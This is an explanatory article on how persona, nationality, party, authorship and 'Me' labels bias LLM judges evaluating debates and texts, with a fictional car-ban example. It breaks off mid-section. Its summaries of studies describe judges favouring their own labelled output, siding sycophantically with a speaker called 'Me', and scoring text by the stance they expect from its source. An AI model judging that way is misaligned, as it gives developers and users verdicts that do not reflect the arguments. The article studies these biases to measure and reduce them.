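# Persona contamination in LLM judges: how knowing a debater's assigned viewpoint biases the verdict, and how blinding is done and tested

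## Debaters with assigned viewpoints and the models that judge them

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or decides between texts. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to rank chatbots, choose training examples for new models, grade essays or review code where human readers would be too slow or too expensive. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) focuses on the reliability of these systems, which still varies considerably between judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The most accurate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human choice 68.8% of the time. The judges called far fewer ties than people did.

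LLM judges sometimes read arguments written by models that were assigned a viewpoint, such as that of an economist or a campaigner. If the input reveals the viewpoint, the judge may score the argument higher or lower because of it. Persona contamination is a change in the verdict caused by information about the persona rather than by the argument itself.

Judges work in two main formats. In direct scoring, the judge reads one text and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses to the same instruction and names the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes pairwise comparison as a function that takes an instruction *i* and two responses, *r<sub>m</sub>* and *r<sub>n</sub>*, and returns *m* or *n*.

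Whether a judge scores responses individually or compares them directly matters because scores are coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that GPT-5, scoring responses from 0 to 100, used only about 20 distinct values and gave identical scores to 67% of response pairs. When it compared responses directly, it almost always picked a winner, even though the prompt allowed a tie. Direct comparison is also easier to bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that the judge liked but that had no bearing on quality. These flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores. Neither experiment involved personas, but a label that slightly biases the judge could plausibly leave a rounded score unchanged and still decide a direct comparison.

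### Why debaters get opposed personas

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving the model a role there to focus its behaviour and tone, and says that a single sentence makes a difference. A persona is a viewpoint, role or character that a prompt assigns to a model. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 papers on debates between models, divides a persona into background (what the debater supposedly knows), personality (how it argues) and stance (the position it must defend).

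In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models opposite answers to defend on a question about a short story, but no personas. Only the debaters could read the story. After three rounds of arguments of at most 150 words each, the judge chose an answer based on the transcript. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the candidate answers.

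*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) added personas to the debaters' system prompts. The researchers drew 500 personas from combinations of six attributes and recorded each persona's first opinion on moral dilemmas taken from Reddit. They then paired personas that disagreed and let them argue for up to five rounds.

Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues counted, 53.6% gave at least two participants different personas and 38.4% used a judge for the final decision. Designers usually vary the personas because agents that share one tend to converge too early and repeat each other's errors. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that in ChatEval, a system in which several models discuss the quality of a response, discussion helped less when all the models had the same persona.

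Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, give a further reason for assigning viewpoints, which applies to questions with no agreed answer. They assign each debater a different theory of knowledge so that the debate covers more positions than any one outlook would. In one experiment, an empiricist and a supernaturalist argued about free will, and the researchers then added a phenomenologist, who starts from lived experience. With the third debater present, the final positions of all participants varied less from run to run. The experiment covered only one topic and one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, with ten runs per configuration.

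Opposed personas also have drawbacks. The outcome depends on which personas the developer picked, and forcing a debater to take a stance can create a conflict where the question doesn't warrant one. Motger and colleagues also cite work in which distinct personas alone did not produce distinct reasoning. Few of the papers they reviewed vary persona diversity on its own, so it is hard to tell which kinds of persona improve a debate.

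Developers sometimes give personas to the judges instead. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024) uses a jury that includes "a retired professor of ethics" and "a social worker", to keep the jurors from all making the same mistake. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) modelled judges on people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, against 69.8% for judges without a persona. Developers intend a judge's persona to affect the verdict, but they give a debater a persona only to produce arguments, which the judge can assess without knowing the persona.

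### An invented example: banning cars from a city centre

The following case is fictional, numbers included. Two debaters argue over whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. Both run on the same model. One has a system prompt that makes it a "libertarian economist", the other a prompt that makes it an "environmental campaigner". With persona labels, meaning explicit statements of which persona produced which argument, the judge reads:

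> Argument A, by the libertarian economist: A ban coerces drivers when a charge would be enough. If drivers pay for the road space they use, the least useful trips will stop first, and a plumber with a van full of tools can still get to work.  
> Argument B, by the environmental campaigner: Children near the market breathe exhaust every school day. Only a ban gives them clean air, because a charge lets anyone with money go on poisoning them.

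Without labels, the judge reads the same sentences under barer headings:

> Argument A: A ban is coercion where a price would do. […]
>
> Argument B: Children near the market breathe exhaust every school day. […]

Withholding or removing persona information before the judge reads the arguments is blinding. On a ten-point scale, the judge gives the economist's argument 7.0 blind and 6.2 labelled. The label effect is the score an argument gets with a label minus the score the same argument gets without one:

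label effect = 6.2 − 7.0 = −0.8

A 0.8-point difference can change the winner when the debate is close. Suppose the campaigner's argument scores 6.6 in both versions. The economist then wins the blind debate by 0.4 points and loses the labelled one by 0.4, although both arguments are unchanged. A verdict flip is a change of winner when only the persona information has changed.

The label effect has to be measured by comparing both runs, because the judge's stated reasons are a poor guide to it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up author labels to pairs of responses and checked whether six judges, including GPT-4o, mentioned the labels when explaining their choices. The judges systematically favoured responses labelled "human", yet the share of explanations that mentioned authorship rarely exceeded 2%. Both runs also have to be repeated,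 because a model can score the same text differently each time.

The lower score is an error because an assigned persona is not evidence about whether a claim is true. A real speaker's expertise and interests are often worth considering, so a reader may trust a doctor's account of a rash or discount a study that a tobacco company paid for. But the "economist" has no training or track record that the "campaigner" lacks, and the developer could swap the two system prompts in a moment. The label shows only which prompt the developer wrote, which has no bearing on whether a road charge would work.

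### Three paths from persona to score

A persona can affect the score through its label, the wording of the argument or the argument's content. In the example above, the judge reads the label "libertarian economist" and marks the argument down. Wording can affect the score even when the heading doesn't name the persona. A judge may associate "coercion" and "price" with libertarian economists, and it may infer the persona from these words or simply respond badly to them. Such clues are called persona leakage. The persona can also change what the debater proposes. A model in the role of an economist is more likely to suggest a charge instead of a ban, and a charge may be the better or the worse policy.

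A judge should base its verdict only on the content of the arguments. The two debaters' scores can therefore differ without contamination. If the economist wins 7.0 to 6.6 in the blind version, its argument may just have been better. The label effect avoids this problem because the words are identical in both runs.

Wording is much harder to isolate. An editor could strike the clue "coercion" from the economist's argument, but that would also remove part of the argument, because the word implies that the city would be using force where a milder tool exists.

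Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, make a similar distinction for debaters that read each other's answers. In their mathematical model, a debater's tendency to follow a peer over itself depends on how strongly it already believed each answer and on the extra weight it gives an answer because it is tagged as its own or a peer's. Belief corresponds roughly to content and the extra weight to the label. The model has no separate term for wording, so it does not describe a debater that recognises its own style after the tags are removed.

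Deleting labels removes only the bias that comes from the labels themselves. Giovannelli and Kent keep personas from their judge so that verdicts depend on the arguments and not on who makes them, and the judge prompt in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) lists the debaters only as "Agent 1" and "Agent 2". In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a judge rates how far one model's reply agrees with another's and is told to ignore assigned roles and apparent model identities. Under any of these arrangements, the judge in the car-ban debate would still see the words "coercion" and "poisoning". Persona-linked bias that remains after blinding is called residual bias.

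### Terminology and neighbouring biases

"Persona contamination" is not a settled term. Research on closely related effects goes under several names:

| Term | Used by | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Source framing | Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* | That a statement comes from another model, or from a person of a given nationality |
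| Identity bias | Choi and colleagues | That an answer is its own or a peer's |
| Attribution bias | Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo* | That a human or an AI wrote a passage |
| Source bias | Marioriyad and colleagues | That a response comes from a human, an expert, a model or an unknown author |

No judge in these experiments saw the opposing personas assigned to two debaters, so the results are relevant to that case only by analogy. The analogy is closest where the researchers kept the text fixed and changed only the label.

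"Contamination" by itself more often means that test data has leaked into a model's training. Khan and colleagues use it in this sense when they check whether a judge can answer the questions without seeing the story or a debate. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) also uses it this way, and reports high contamination of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 on four of five language datasets. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) lists persona as a type of contamination, but it is about a security weakness in agents that use software tools and involves no debate or judge.

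Other biases can shift a verdict even when no persona is involved. Position bias is a preference for an argument because of its place in the prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their judges chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot for 4.2%. Length bias is a preference for the longer text. The same judges chose the longer text in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2%. Self-preference is a judge's preference for the output of its own model or model family. It appeared in nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, and ranged from 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points.

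A judge might favour its own work because it recognises it (self-preference) or because someone has marked it as its own (the label effect). Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list, so the judges could not recognise a model by its prose style. Without labels, overall self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. With labels, the judges scored sets marked as their own above sets marked as another model's, regardless of which model had picked them.

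The standard precautions against position and length bias do not remove a label effect. Khan and colleagues had the judge read each debate twice, once with the debaters' order swapped, and capped the length of the arguments. In the car-ban debate, swapping the order would move the label "libertarian economist" along with the argument, so the averaged score could still be 0.8 points too low.

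## How a source label changes the rating of the same text

Germani and Spitale measured the effect of source labels on political statements with four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model first wrote 50 one-paragraph statements on each of 24 topics, which ranged from vaccination mandates to the war in Gaza, for a total of 4,800 statements. The prompt asked for the position the model thought was right.

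All four models then rated every statement under ten conditions. In the blind condition, the prompt gave only the topic and the text. In the other nine, it also attributed the text, truly or falsely, to "a person", a person from the US, France or China, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name and country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China". The models rated how far they agreed with the text and added a short explanation, producing 192,000 ratings in total. The original ratings run from 0 to 1, but the figures below use a scale from 0 to 100.

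### Nationality labels on political statements

Without a source label, the models' average agreement with the texts was above 90 for every combination of rater and writer, and mostly around 95. Scores this high have little room to rise, so the experiment is much better at detecting labels that lower a text's rating than labels that raise it.

The label "a person from China" lowered average agreement in all four models. Although Deepseek Reasoner comes from a Chinese company, it had the largest average label effect, at −6.18 points across all topics.

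On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza), its agreement fell by 24.43 points. Agreement fell by 14.22 points for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.64 for o3-mini.

The effect varied even within international politics. On Ukraine, the China label lowered Deepseek Reasoner's agreement by 23.19 points. On Gaza, the same label raised its agreement by 1.17 points, while "a person from the US" lowered it by 1.47. Mistral's agreement on Gaza also rose slightly for the Chinese source, by 0.9 points, and fell by 1.78 for the American one. If the 24.43-point average weights the three topics equally, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51 points. On environmental topics, the China label had no visible effect.

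*Science Advances* published the study in November 2025. The abstract, reprinted in the University of Zurich's *New Publication* notice, confirms the number of statements, topics and ratings, and the finding that the China label lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in Deepseek Reasoner. It gives no effect sizes, so the figures here come from the preprint. The university's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports a drop of "up to 75 percent" for Deepseek on topics such as Taiwan. That is a maximum, so it can be far larger than the average of 24.43 points.

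### The stance that a model expects from a source

One of the Taiwan statements shows how the label could have such a large effect. Grok 2 had written a paragraph in favour of recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state, citing democracy and self-determination. When the prompt named the author as "a person", Deepseek Reasoner gave the paragraph 85. Its explanation assessed the argument's coherence and noted that the text did not address the complexities of the One-China policy, under which Taiwan is part of China. When the author became "a person from China", the rating fell to 0. The model now rejected the statement in its explanation because it conflicted with the One-China principle, and added in its reasoning that a Chinese person would be expected to support that principle.

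Germani and Spitale conclude that the model infers a stance from the source and then evaluates the text from that stance. A text that doesn't fit loses points, however well it argues. They found the same pattern in other cases:

| Position of the statement | Rater | Rating with "a person" | Rating with a nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign state | Deepseek Reasoner | 85 | 0 (China) |
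| Russia is to blame for the war in Ukraine | Deepseek Reasoner | 95 | 15 (China) |
| The media should be free of government control | Deepseek Reasoner | 95 | 20 (China) |
| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95 | 0 (US) |

The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, and most ratings changed far less. The healthcare case is the most informative of the four because it involves another model and another country. Grok 2's stated reason for its zero was that the proposal did not match the American healthcare system. A general bias against Chinese authors would not explain that rating, or the small gain for Chinese authors on Gaza.

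Germani and Spitale also consider a rival explanation, that developers may have trained some models to repeat official positions on sensitive subjects. In one example, Deepseek Reasoner's reasoning showed a conflict between assessing the argument and staying in line with the Chinese government. In another, it gave a statement for Taiwanese independence 50 points blind and 0 when the prompt said that Deepseek Reasoner had written it. The label also said "from China", so an expected stance could explain the drop, but so could training that makes the model more careful about statements in its own name.

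The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations because the models chose which positions to defend. A better test would attribute two statements to "a person from China", one for Taiwanese independence and one against it. If ratings drop because a statement conflicts with the stance expected of its source, only the pro-independence statement should lose points.

### What this implies for persona labels

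A persona label usually indicates a stance more clearly than a nationality does. A judge given the label "libertarian economist" can predict most of the argument. In the car-ban debate, the economist argues as expected, so a penalty for a mismatch between label and argument would not lower the economist's score. The hypothetical 0.8-point drop would need another cause, such as a judge that scores libertarians lower in general.

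The penalty would apply if the economist broke character, for example by conceding in the second round that a charge won't protect the children near the market and that this one street needs a ban. A blind judge could credit the concession as a sound response to the evidence. A judge that sees the persona label might mark it down because libertarian economists don't support bans. Judges that see labels would then reward debaters for sticking to their assigned positions, even where the other side has the better argument. This is a prediction from the nationality results, and none of the experiments in this section tested it.

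Germani and Spitale's nationality test differs from judging a debate between personas in two important ways. Their models rated their own agreement with a single statement, whereas a debate judge normally has to decide which of two sides argued better. The source may influence a model's agreement more than its assessment of an argument. The labels also differ, because a nationality belongs to a person who exists apart from the text and says little about most of that person's opinions, while a persona exists only to produce a certain kind of argument. A persona could therefore give the judge a stronger expectation of the debater's stance, or the judge could recognise it as a role and disregard it.

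### Party labels on ambiguous statements

Political parties are closer to personas than nationalities are, since a party name stands for a set of positions. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) used LLMs to repeat an experiment first done with human coders. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 classified 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Each statement had five versions, one without a party and four with a party name inserted after "We".

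The models moved their answers towards the position each party is known for. Compared with giving no party name, naming the Greens made a "positive" answer 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" answer 17.2 points more likely. The ten human coders in the original experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, while the models also reacted to the two centrist parties.

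In this experiment, a party's expected stance influenced ratings when the text was ambiguous, but statements were not penalized for departing from that stance. Of the statements that GPT-4o called neutral without a party name, 18% became positive under the Social Democrats' name and none became negative. Human coders changed similar shares to positive and to negative. When a statement already sounded negative and carried the Freedom Party's name, the models called it negative almost every time, while people did so 80% of the time.

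A judge could misread a debater in the same way. The economist's remark that drivers should "pay for the road space they use" could support a modest charge or the privatisation of streets. A judge who sees the label may assume the more libertarian reading and score a proposal the debater never made.

A party's name can help a researcher work out what the party meant by "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", but it doesn't help a judge who has to assess the argument as written. Even when the models were told to ignore the party, their answers still changed with the party name.

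The party effect also depended on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran the same test on 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues. The models' ratings did not consistently differ by party, because the models did not clearly associate each party with a position on these issues. Naming any party still made GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings more negative and GPT-4o's less negative.

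### Grading an answer when the user has a persona

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a role makes a model more or less capable, a common question in persona research, and then used the model as a grader. The study used 1,800 multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B.

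In the first experiment, the system prompt assigned the model a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status, for example "You are a female." The researchers made 720 comparisons of test scores between personas within each group, across models and subjects. Only five differences were statistically significant, and two remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

In the second experiment, the persona belonged to the user. The prompt said that the user was male or female, gave the user's answer to a question and asked the model whether that answer was correct. The model could reply only "Yes" or "No". In some subjects, the model now accepted the woman's answer significantly more often than the man's, including when the answer was wrong. No subject showed a significant difference in the man's favor.

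The researchers did not correct these results for multiple comparisons. Four models, 18 subjects and two kinds of answer make 144 comparisons, of which about seven could be significant by chance. But chance would produce differences in both directions, so the fact that the differences consistently point the same way is better evidence than how many there are.

The two experiments suggest that a persona can affect how a grader marks answers even when it barely changes their quality. So a developer can't rule out contamination in a persona debate by checking that all the debaters perform equally well. The comparison with debate is imperfect, because the user in the grading experiment spoke directly to the grader, and the model may have been trying to please the user. A debate judge usually reads about the debaters in the third person, and switching between first and third person can change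 a verdict.

### "Human" and "AI" as author labels

Researchers have tested human-or-AI authorship labels in more varied ways than any other source label. Haverals and Martin took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which of two passages fitted the style better. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels and some saw reversed labels.

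| Share of choices for the GPT-4 passage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The last two rows differ by 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models, which is the effect of swapping both labels at once. The models chose the GPT-4 passage 19.6 points less often with correct labels than with no labels, and 14.7 points more often with reversed labels than with none. All thirteen models preferred the passage labeled as human, and each had a larger bias than the human average. Describing the machine as "an award-winning AI" did not remove the bias.

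A second experiment used 14 models as both writers and judges. Each judge compared the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. The verdict flipped in 32.5% of 5,846 such pairs.

The judges' explanations changed along with their choices. For a Cockney version of the story, the human translator spelled words to show the accent, while GPT-4 mainly added slang. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the human translator's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent" when the labels were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as GPT-4's. The judges picked GPT-4's version 23.1% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 89.7% of the time when it was labeled as human.

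The labels affected judgements on some criteria more than others. When a judge discussed clarity under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favour the other text in 9.0% of cases. For compliance with a formal rule, it switched in 30.1%, which is surprising because rules are easier to check. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The models chose this failed attempt 28.9% of the time under correct labels and 63.9% under reversed ones. People chose it less often when it was labelled as human-written. Labels may therefore still affect a persona judge's verdict, even if its scoring guide lists criteria that sound objective.

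The same kind of label had a much smaller effect in Germani and Spitale's experiment. Compared with no source, attributing a statement to "an LLM" lowered agreement by 0.85 points in Mistral, 0.53 in Deepseek Reasoner and 0.34 in Grok 2, and raised it by 0.60 in o3-mini. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Haverals and Martin asked about literary style, where there is rarely a right answer, and forced a choice between two passages with opposite labels. A persona debate about policy shares both features, so their larger figures may be the better guide to it.

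### Labels on models from 2026

Most of these results come from models that are now one or more generations old. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Popov took four of his own texts and changed only the filename, which he included in the prompt. The filename was either just "Document" or ended in "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Each model scored the writing quality from 0 to 10, with 152 repetitions for every combination of text and filename.

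The average effects were small. Compared with the plain filename and "Sergey", the names of AI models lowered scores from GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.09 points and from Gemini 4 Argon by 0.20, and raised scores from Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.12. GPT-6.1 Sol scored "Chen" and "Sergey" almost the same, and the other two models scored "Chen" about 0.05 points lower.

The effects on some single texts were much larger than these averages. Gemini 4 Argon scored Popov's economics exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", and his book extract 0.35 points lower. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores for the book extract differed by 0.85 points between the best and worst filenames, slightly more than the invented label effect in the car-ban debate.

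Four texts are too few to tell what makes the difference, so Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by models, comparing AI labels with human names only. All three judges scored texts lower under AI labels, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. The effect may have reversed for Claude Sonnet 5.5 because the first comparison included the plain filename, which often scored worse than a human name. Popov also estimated that about 63% of the variation between labels was constant across texts for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, where a label's effect depended mainly on the text it was attached to.

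The label's effect also depended on how it reached the judge. When Popov sent the exam answer through an API, the label "Claude" raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 3.56 to 4.25. When he pasted the text into Anthropic's software, the label made no difference. When the model opened an uploaded file, the label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This check covered one text and one model, but it suggests that developers should test labels in the exact set-up the judge will use.

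Newer models may still have the nationality bias, despite the weak effect of "Chen". A surname is a weaker cue than "a person from China", and Popov's texts covered topics such as junior chess in Wales, on which nobody expects a Chinese author to hold a particular view. If the bias comes from the stance a model expects the author to take, any model should show little of it on these texts. Repeating the Taiwan test on current models would be a better check.

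### Which label effects recur

The preference for human over AI authors is the most consistent result. All thirteen of Haverals and Martin's judges showed it, as did all three of Popov's when he compared AI labels with human names. Marioriyad and colleagues also found it, with judges ranking responses attributed to an "expert" first, followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown". The size of the preference varies widely, from a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale to a third of all forced choices.

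Labels that tell a judge it is reading its own work have much less predictable effects. In Chae and colleagues' experiment with story ingredients, all ten judges preferred "your own selection", by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, three of four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt named them as its author. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored Popov's exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored his book extract 0.56 points lower. Differences in wording may explain part of the disagreement. "Your own" indicates only ownership, while "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China" also names a company and a country, about which the judge may have expectations.

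The effects of nationality and party labels depend most clearly on the topic. These labels have large effects where the judge associates the source with a definite position, as on Taiwan or Austrian immigration policy, and little or no consistent effect elsewhere. Persona labels probably behave the same way, because developers choose personas for the positions they bring to a debate. If so, a judge could penalise an economist persona in debates about cars and favour it in debates about trade, yet look unbiased in an average over many topics. A developer would have to measure the label effect for each pairing of persona and topic.

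The studies also differ on whether naming a source raises or lowers a text's rating. Three of Germani and Spitale's four models gave their highest ratings to statements without a source, whereas Popov's judges tended to score a text higher under a human name than under a plain filename. Because "unknown" authors ranked low, a developer who replaces "libertarian economist" with "unknown debater" removes the stance but may introduce a different penalty.

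## How a judge takes over one side's viewpoint

A judge can take over a debater's viewpoint from its own instructions or from the conversation it runs in, even when both arguments carry neutral headings such as "Argument A". Removing persona labels from the arguments does not help, because the viewpoint is in the judge's part of the input.

### Four routes in the car-ban debate

The simplest route is a shared conversation. Suppose a model has just argued the economist's side, and the developer asks for the verdict in the same conversation:

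> The debate is over. Which argument was stronger, A or B?

The question is neutral, but the system prompt still makes the model a "libertarian economist", and Argument A is the model's own earlier reply. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same output more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a new conversation. Stating who wrote the output has little effect. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model that reviewed its work in a fresh session did better than one that reviewed it repeatedly in the original session, although the two kinds of review also differed in language.

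A judge in a fresh conversation can still inherit a viewpoint from a copied prompt. The economist's system prompt may contain useful background, such as the city's traffic figures, so a developer might duplicate it and change only the task:

> You are a libertarian economist. Read both arguments and name the winner.

This example is easy to spot, but in a prompt of several pages, the developer could delete the job title and overlook a later sentence such as "Assume that people know best how to spend their own time and money."

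Scoring criteria can favour one side without describing any character at all:

> Give more points to the argument that better respects drivers' freedom of choice.

Under this rule, the campaigner loses points for proposing a ban, however well it shows that a ban would clean the air. A criterion such as "protects children from harm" would instead favour the campaigner. Judging how well each side supports its claims and answers the other's objections would favour neither.

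The last route is a single word in the transcript. Chat software often marks a person's own messages as "Me", and a transcript exported from the economist's side could keep that tag:

> Me: A ban coerces drivers when a charge would be enough.

The campaigner's argument appears under an ordinary name. The judge isn't told to take a side, but it now reads the debate as one participant's account.

### One speaker renamed "Me"

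*Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation* (Farzi, Dietz and Carton, 2026) tested this last route by changing only a username. The researchers used discussions between Wikipedia editors from a collection called Conversations Gone Awry, in which crowdworkers had marked the comments that contained personal attacks. They kept only discussions with exactly one attack, which always came in the final comment, so each discussion had one known attacker. Each had two to nine participants, with an average of three.

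The models read a transcript and answered one of three questions: whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made the attack, or whose behaviour was more problematic. In the neutral version, all speakers appeared under their usernames. The other versions replaced one speaker's username with "Me", both in front of that person's comments and in the list of possible answers, but left the comments unchanged. Each speaker was labelled "Me" in turn, and every version came both with and without the attacking comment.

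Farzi and colleagues ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows how often the models named the attacker, except in the last two rows, which show how often they answered that an attack had occurred.

| Question | No "Me" | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour was worse? (attack visible) | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
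| Whose behaviour was worse? (attack hidden) | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
| Who made the attack? (visible) | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Who made the attack? (hidden) | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Was there an attack? (visible) | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Was there an attack? (hidden) | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

The question about behaviour has no certain answer, because someone else may have behaved worse earlier in the discussion. The experiment can still measure bias, because the comments are identical across each row, so an unbiased judge would give the same answers in all three columns.

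Calling the attacker "Me" lowered the blame on that person by 8.2 percentage points when the attack was visible and by 9.9 when it was hidden, but changed how often the models detected the attack by less than one point. Even in cases where a model had detected a visible attack, blame on the attacker fell from 67.7% to 57.7%.

Of the three questions, the one about behaviour is closest to judging a debate, because both require an overall assessment of the participants. The effect on blame was also larger when the models lacked the most important piece of evidence. A debate judge may therefore be most susceptible when the arguments are about equally good.

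### Changed verdicts and false improvements

Averages do not show how many individual verdicts changed, so Farzi and colleagues calculated a corruption rate, which covers only judgments that were correct in the neutral version. For blame, a judgment is correct if the model named the attacker.

corruption rate = correct judgments that became wrong / (correct judgments that became wrong + judgments correct both times)

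When the attacker was "Me", the corruption rate for blame was 26.8% if the attack was visible and 40.6% if it was hidden. For naming the person who made the attack, the rates were 15.3% and 30.5%.

The 40.6% corruption rate is much larger than the 9.9-point fall in the average because it leaves out judgments that were wrong at first, some of which became correct. It also includes random changes. For detecting a hidden attack, the corruption rate was 17.1% although average detection moved by only 0.2 points, which means many answers must have changed in both directions for reasons unrelated to "Me". The change in the average is a better estimate of the bias than the corruption rate, which shows how unstable single verdicts are.

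When someone other than the attacker was named "Me", the models blamed the attacker 3.8 points more often with the attack visible and 6.6 points more often with it hidden. They may not have judged better, because a model that avoids blaming "Me" has fewer answers to choose from. If only two people spoke, the attacker is the only one left, and the model can be right without assessing anybody's behaviour.

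Farzi and colleagues checked this explanation by asking who made the attack. In discussions between two people, calling the innocent speaker "Me" raised accuracy by 13.1 points with the attack visible and by 16.2 with it hidden. With six speakers, where ruling out "Me" still left five candidates, accuracy changed by only −0.7 points with the attack visible and +1.1 with it hidden.

Most debates have two sides, so a judge that avoids ruling against "Me" gives "Me" the win. If the economist has the better argument in a developer's test debates, renaming the economist "Me" will make the judge look more accurate. The same judge will make more mistakes when the campaigner has the better argument.

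### Which models favoured "Me", and possible reasons

The size of the effect varied widely between models. When the attack was visible, blame on the attacker fell by 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.1 in Mistral-7B and 2.1 in GPT-4.1 mini. Mistral's small change does not make it a reliable judge, because it blamed "Me" in 21.1% of the cases where "Me" was innocent, about twice as often as Llama did.

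Three of the four models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and all four are old by late-2026 standards. The results show that the effect exists and varies a great deal, but they are a poor guide to its size in current judges.

Farzi and colleagues link the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A model may take "Me" to be the person who sent the transcript and side with that person. Training data could also contribute. In online forums where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, readers blame the narrator less often than the others involved, so a model may learn to associate first-person accounts with being in the right.

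A judge could also take "Me" to mean itself, especially if the transcript comes from a model that shares its name. It would probably then favour "Me" as well, consistent with the effect of the "your own" label in the story-ingredient experiment. But when Chae and colleagues had models review proposals under similar labels, the effect reversed for one criterion, feasibility.

The neutral version of the "Me" experiment used real Wikipedia usernames, so renaming a speaker to "Me" also removed a name that may have influenced the model. A version with a placeholder such as "Speaker 1" would separate these effects and be closer to a blinded debate between "Argument A" and "Argument B".

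### Personas that developers choose for a judge

A copied prompt or a one-sided criterion accidentally gives the judge a persona. Experiments that deliberately assign a persona show how much such instructions can change a verdict.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as graders. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and a student model's answer, and decided whether the student was right. Five judges repeated the task under six personas, including a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher and an industry professional. Each combination of judge, persona and response length covered 64,824 judgments on math, science and general reasoning problems.

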